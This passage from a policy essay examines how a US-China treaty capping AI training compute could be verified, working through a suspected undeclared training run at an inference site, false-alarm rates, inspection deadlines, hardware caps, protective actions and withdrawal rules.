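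The official's test is easier to apply than a purpose test because it depends on what happened outside the company, so nobody has to decide what the experiment was for. Scannell's reading, though, seems closer to the exemption's ordinary meaning. The official's test would also be of little use for a limit on capabilities research, because a successful experiment may have no effect outside the company until long afterwards. Andrš (2026) argues more broadly, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, that even models a company never releases to the public may fall under the Act.

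By December 6 the Commission had opened no formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a spokesperson as saying it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. They also said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Treating them that way would extend the Commission's oversight further into the testing phase than its official had suggested in October.

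## How a dispute over compute could lead to accusation or withdrawal

The European Commission can demand documents from an AI company and fine it. No institution has that kind of power over the United States and China, so a dispute between them about compute would probably unfold like the earlier disputes over radars and missiles.

### Where AI diplomacy stands

China and the United States agreed at their September 2026 summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

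On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned U.S.-China channel as a way to warn quickly of serious incidents. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

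Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told a television interviewer that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

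OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is one page long and calls for four layers of controls and auditing, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Independent auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies promised to try to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

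None of these arrangements limits training compute. American or Chinese officials could use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious data centre in the other country, but neither government has publicly promised to answer.

### An inference site that seems to be training

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty with the limits in MIRI's draft, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP and post-training at 10^23 FLOP. Any training above 10^22 FLOP must be declared and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

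The host country has declared that a 5,000-chip site only runs finished models for customers. For ten days, a monitor on the site's network records regular bursts of traffic between servers, like those seen when chips share training updates. The rival country asks for an explanation. The site's owner replies that it was using only 5% of the chips to improve a medical assistant with reinforcement learning.

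At the speeds used earlier, 5% of this site performs about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP a day. Suppose also that 90% of the work went to generating rollouts and only 10% to adjusting weights. The host's position then depends on the true share of chips and on what the treaty counts:

| Share of chips | What counts | FLOP in ten days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Weight adjustments only | 8.6 × 10^21 | Lawful without a declaration |
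| 5% | Rollouts as well | 8.6 × 10^22 | Unlawful without a declaration and approval |
| 20% | Rollouts as well | 3.5 × 10^23 | Prohibited, at more than three times the post-training limit |

Inspectors cannot answer either question from the bursts of traffic. To find out how many chips were being used for training, they would need job records and perhaps a chance to re-run some of the work. That access could also show them how the company trains its models and what its customers ask. If the host's military or intelligence agencies use the same site, the inspectors might learn about them too.

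The two governments could each respond in more than one way:

| Stage | Honest host | Cheating host | Rival that wants an answer | Rival that wants a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | Explains the medical product | Gives the same explanation | Gives the dates and times of the bursts | Gives too little detail for the host to answer |
| Request for access | Shows some records and withholds the rest to protect secrets | Shows some records and withholds the rest to hide the run | Asks only for what it needs to work out the share of chips | Demands the whole site and expects a refusal |
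| Formal consultation | Stops the disputed work while experts study it | Keeps talking until the run is finished | Accepts a joint measurement | Sets a deadline that the host cannot meet |
| Public charge | Publishes what it safely can | Accuses the rival of something similar | Publishes evidence that others can check | Announces a violation and withdraws |

An honest host and a cheating one look much the same in the first two stages. They first become easier to tell apart when the rival asks the host to stop the disputed work, because a cheat would have to give up the model it was trying to train, while an honest owner would lose some time and money. The test isn't perfect, because a cheat might already have finished training, and an honest government might refuse on principle to shut down a business at a rival's request.

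The host government may also be wrong without lying, because it has to rely on what the company tells it, and the company may have hidden the run from it too. Under the draft, the host would still be responsible.

Proof that the product was medical might not satisfy the rival. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that a model trained to help with medical diagnosis could be adapted to sort battlefield casualties. The more general a model is, the less the rival can infer from its stated purpose about how else its owner could use it.

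### How often an alarm would be false

The rival would also have to decide how seriously to take the alarm. Suppose monitors check 200 sites once a week and wrongly flag an honest site 0.5% of the time:

200 sites × 52 weeks × 0.005 = 52 false alarms a year

Suppose also that there is one real breach a year and the monitors have a 90% chance of catching it. That adds an average of 0.9 true alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is:

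0.9 / (52 + 0.9) = about 2%

A second check on every flagged site would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first. If it also catches 90% of real breaches and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the results are:

| | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the breach | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 52 | 90% | About 2% |
| Two independent checks | About 0.5 | 81% | About 60% |

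The second check also makes the real breach more likely to go undetected. Even after both checks, roughly two alarms in five would be false, which is too many to justify a public accusation without further evidence.

These rates are illustrative, but a much lower rate would not remove the problem. The power-meter test that Kimpson and colleagues simulated wrongly flagged about 0.1% of honest facilities a day. Across 200 sites, that would produce about 73 false alarms a year.

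It is also hard to make the two checks independent, because an innocent job whose network traffic looks like training may also draw power like training. If the second check confirmed 30% of the first check's false alarms instead of 1%, about 16 false alarms a year would remain, and only about 5% of the confirmed alarms would be real. In the worked case, both checks would correctly detect that some chips were training. A better detector of training cannot settle the dispute, which is over how much training there was and whether the treaty allowed it.

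The arithmetic also depends on how much cheating a government expects. A government that expects ten breaches a year instead of one would conclude that about 15% of first alarms are real, and that about 94% of those that pass an independent second check are real. Two governments could therefore agree on the instruments' error rates and still disagree about how likely an alarm is to be real. Leitenberg noticed a similar circularity in judgments about biological research.

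### Daley's argument about spying and certainty

Daley argues that better monitoring may not end a dispute like this, because the obstacles to verification make one another worse. He considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. This would give each side warning of the other's runs without limiting them.

If his argument applies to the worked case, the host would restrict access because it fears that the rival will use an inspection to spy. The rival would then be uncertain about the training run, and opponents of the treaty in its capital would use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof. Providing that proof would require more intrusive inspection, which would give the host more reason to fear spying than it had at the start.

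Daley thinks AI speeds up this cycle. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite pictures, hiring and publications. The host must also consider what its rival might use future AI systems to infer from data stored today. A government could therefore become less willing to accept monitoring as the monitoring system improves.

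The failed negotiations over nuclear inspections in 1963 and biological inspections in 2001 fit parts of this account. But the cycle can stop when inspections resolve the question in dispute, as the joint measurements at nuclear test sites did for the United States and the Soviet Union in 1988. Those measurements were intrusive but narrow.

With a similar aim, Daley proposes monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. In the worked case, such a system might report only how much training the chips did. Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six limited tasks, but Daley concedes that nobody has shown the approach can work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

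He also wants both governments to test monitoring methods together before their positions harden. They would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test and report the range of uncertainty. Opponents could still object to the treaty, but they would find it harder to treat every imaginable form of cheating as proof that verification had failed.

His argument assumes that each country wants warning of what the other is doing. If the leading country thinks its lead could become permanent, it has little reason to give its rival any warning, and no monitoring design would change that.

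### Whether a cap on hardware avoids the problem

A simpler approach would be to limit the number of chips, regardless of their use. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over what words mean. If a treaty allowed a country 5,000 chips and inspectors counted 6,000, the country could not excuse the excess by saying it used the chips to develop a medical product.

A country can train a forbidden model with far fewer chips than it needs to serve customers. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so they would let people keep clusters of up to 16 without monitoring. But a national cap low enough to stop the 5,000-chip site from training a forbidden model would leave almost no capacity for ordinary AI services.

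A cap on a country's total compute has the same weakness. A country allowed 10^26 FLOP a year could use 1% of its allowance for a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP, so the rival would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

Caps might still slow Daley's cycle, because they would limit how large a breach could be and because counting chips reveals less than reading job records. But they would also shift some of the argument to whether the other side had hidden chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with the capacity of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite hard to find. A government accused of having a secret site would have to prove that it did not exist, which can be harder than explaining a known site.

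*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, is more optimistic about finding out what chips are doing. It proposes that inspectors work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware. These inspections would make a secret training run much harder to organise, but they would also give a rival's inspectors the kind of access that Daley expects governments to resist.

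### Definitions and thresholds

The definitions in Scher and colleagues' draft would settle part of the example dispute. They count reinforcement learning as training, so the owner could not call the work ordinary inference. They also count every operation in full, even if the chips use a less precise number format, so the owner could not claim a discount for 8-bit arithmetic. But the definition of a training run does not specifically mention rollouts, a gap that one more sentence in the treaty could close. The definition covers any process that "optimizes" a model's weights, and the host could argue that generating text does not optimise anything.

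If rollouts count, the owner admits to a violation by giving its innocent explanation. Even on 5% of the chips, the medical work would have passed 10^22 FLOP after about 28 hours, and the owner had not declared it.

The draft also lets its technical agency approve exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. If the owner had applied for one beforehand, inspectors could have overseen the work and the alarm might not have caused a dispute. But the agency would have to judge what a model was for, so exemptions would bring back some of the arguments over purpose that the numerical limit was meant to avoid.

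Under another clause, the parties would assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. The accuser would not have to prove intent, as with the counting rules in SALT II. But the consequences would be far more serious, because under the draft a supposed attempt to build superintelligence could justify a military attack.

The head of the technical agency could also change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This is much faster than amending most treaties, but it could create disputes if the limit fell during a training run. The medical project's total would be about 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP on day six. If the agency cut the post-training limit to 5 × 10^22 FLOP that day, the project would exceed the new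 limit even though it was within the old one. The parties would need a rule for work already under way, such as a short period in which to stop it.

### Consultation and inspection against the clock

The draft sets much shorter deadlines for consultation than earlier treaties. A government that receives a question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days, compared with up to ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the other government finds the answer unsatisfactory, it can ask the Executive Council to help or to order a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host must then give access within 24 hours.

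Even if the Council decided immediately, the process would take six days, five for an answer and one for access. In that time the 5,000-chip site could perform about 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP if all its chips were training, just over the treaty's ceiling. A cheating host could therefore start a forbidden run when the question arrived and finish it before inspectors entered.

Progress in AI would shorten the available time further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took six days to train when the treaty began would take two days after one year and 16 hours after two. The draft's research ban is meant to slow this trend, but Scher and colleagues think some progress might continue anyway. Shortening the deadline from five days to three would help only briefly, and an honest company might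 need that time to assemble its records.

A better remedy is to stop the work while the governments talk. Under the draft, a site must switch off its AI hardware if the technical agency decides it cannot verify what the chips are doing. In the worked case, this would prevent a cheat from using the consultation to finish a run, and it would give the governments more time to examine the evidence. But each member of the Executive Council can veto the agency's decisions, so the host could block the shutdown. A rival could also abuse the rule by raising one doubt after another to keep a competitor's chips idle. Limiting the length and number of pauses would reduce this risk.

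The challenge inspection has a similar weakness. The Council can order one only by consensus, so the United States or China can block an inspection of a site on its own territory. The draft also requires the host to approve the inspectors. These rules guard against spying, but they make the inspection least reliable in the dispute most likely to break the treaty. The treaty could instead let an inspection go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it, under a voting rule that prevented the accused government from blocking it alone.

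The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in each country. If all 200 sites in the earlier example were in one country, that would be too few for a rival that wanted an inspection after every first alarm, but ample for one that waited for a second, independent check.

Inspectors might still arrive to find nothing. The draft lets officials search people and vehicles that leave the site during the 24 hours before the inspection. But a model with 20 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 40 gigabytes and could leave over a network in about seven minutes at 100 megabytes a second. The inspectors would do better if monitors had already kept a tamper-proof record of what the chips did. Daley similarly argues that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but not a warning.

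### Responses short of withdrawal

Daley proposes graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of access to each other's markets. In the worked case, the first alarm would justify a private question, since it has about a 2% chance of being real. An alarm that survived a second, independent check could justify a pause and an inspection. Sanctions or the removal of chips could wait until inspectors had established how much training had taken place.

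Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in compute use, and on the steps that each sign would trigger. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that governments choose to comply. An agreed list would make it harder for the rival to invent a harsher response after the alarm, but it could not settle whether the alarm was correct.

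The draft gives the Executive Council a range of responses, from extra monitoring to sanctions, but it would need consensus to find a violation, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The UN Security Council could not resolve Russia's charge about Ukrainian laboratories for a similar reason.

The draft also allows "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. A government would need credible evidence and would normally have to try other measures first, but in an emergency it could act without the Council's approval. The Council would review the action afterwards, and again the United States or China could block a finding against itself. To prevent abuse, the draft prohibits using these actions as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims, and it requires a public statement of the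 target and the conditions for stopping.

They argue that writing down the rules is safer because rival powers would threaten such attacks anyway. But the other parties would promise not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression. A rival that wanted to damage the host's AI industry could justify an attack by citing the undeclared medical training, the treaty's assumption about the training's aim and the short time available. If the alarm later proved mistaken, the host would already have lost the site. This is a strong reason to require confirmation from a second source before any use of force, even if that gives a cheat more time.

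### Leaving the treaty

The rival might instead withdraw. The draft keeps the traditional wording about extraordinary events and supreme interests, and a government could easily cite an unresolved dispute over the site as such an event. It would have to give 12 months' notice but, unlike under the ABM Treaty and the NPT, would not have to name the events behind its decision. If it did have to name them, other governments could compare its stated reason with the evidence and with its earlier complaints, though it could still use a pretext.

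The draft deters withdrawal mainly through the conditions it places on a departing country. During the 12 months, the country must give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the other parties' supervision. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. If these terms held, a government that wanted to escape the limits and build more powerful AI would gain little by using the medical project as an excuse to leave.

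They might not hold, because a government that left in order to train larger models would have a strong reason to keep its chips. The 5,000-chip site alone could perform about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 12 months, 63 times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

Stronger options include switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters. Such a switch would make withdrawal much less attractive and could stop a forbidden run within moments. But a rival could also use it, after a false alarm or on a pretext, to shut down chips that an honest country's hospitals, businesses and military systems depend on. A less drastic design would use chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. The host country would then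 have some time to contest an accusation before its chips stopped.
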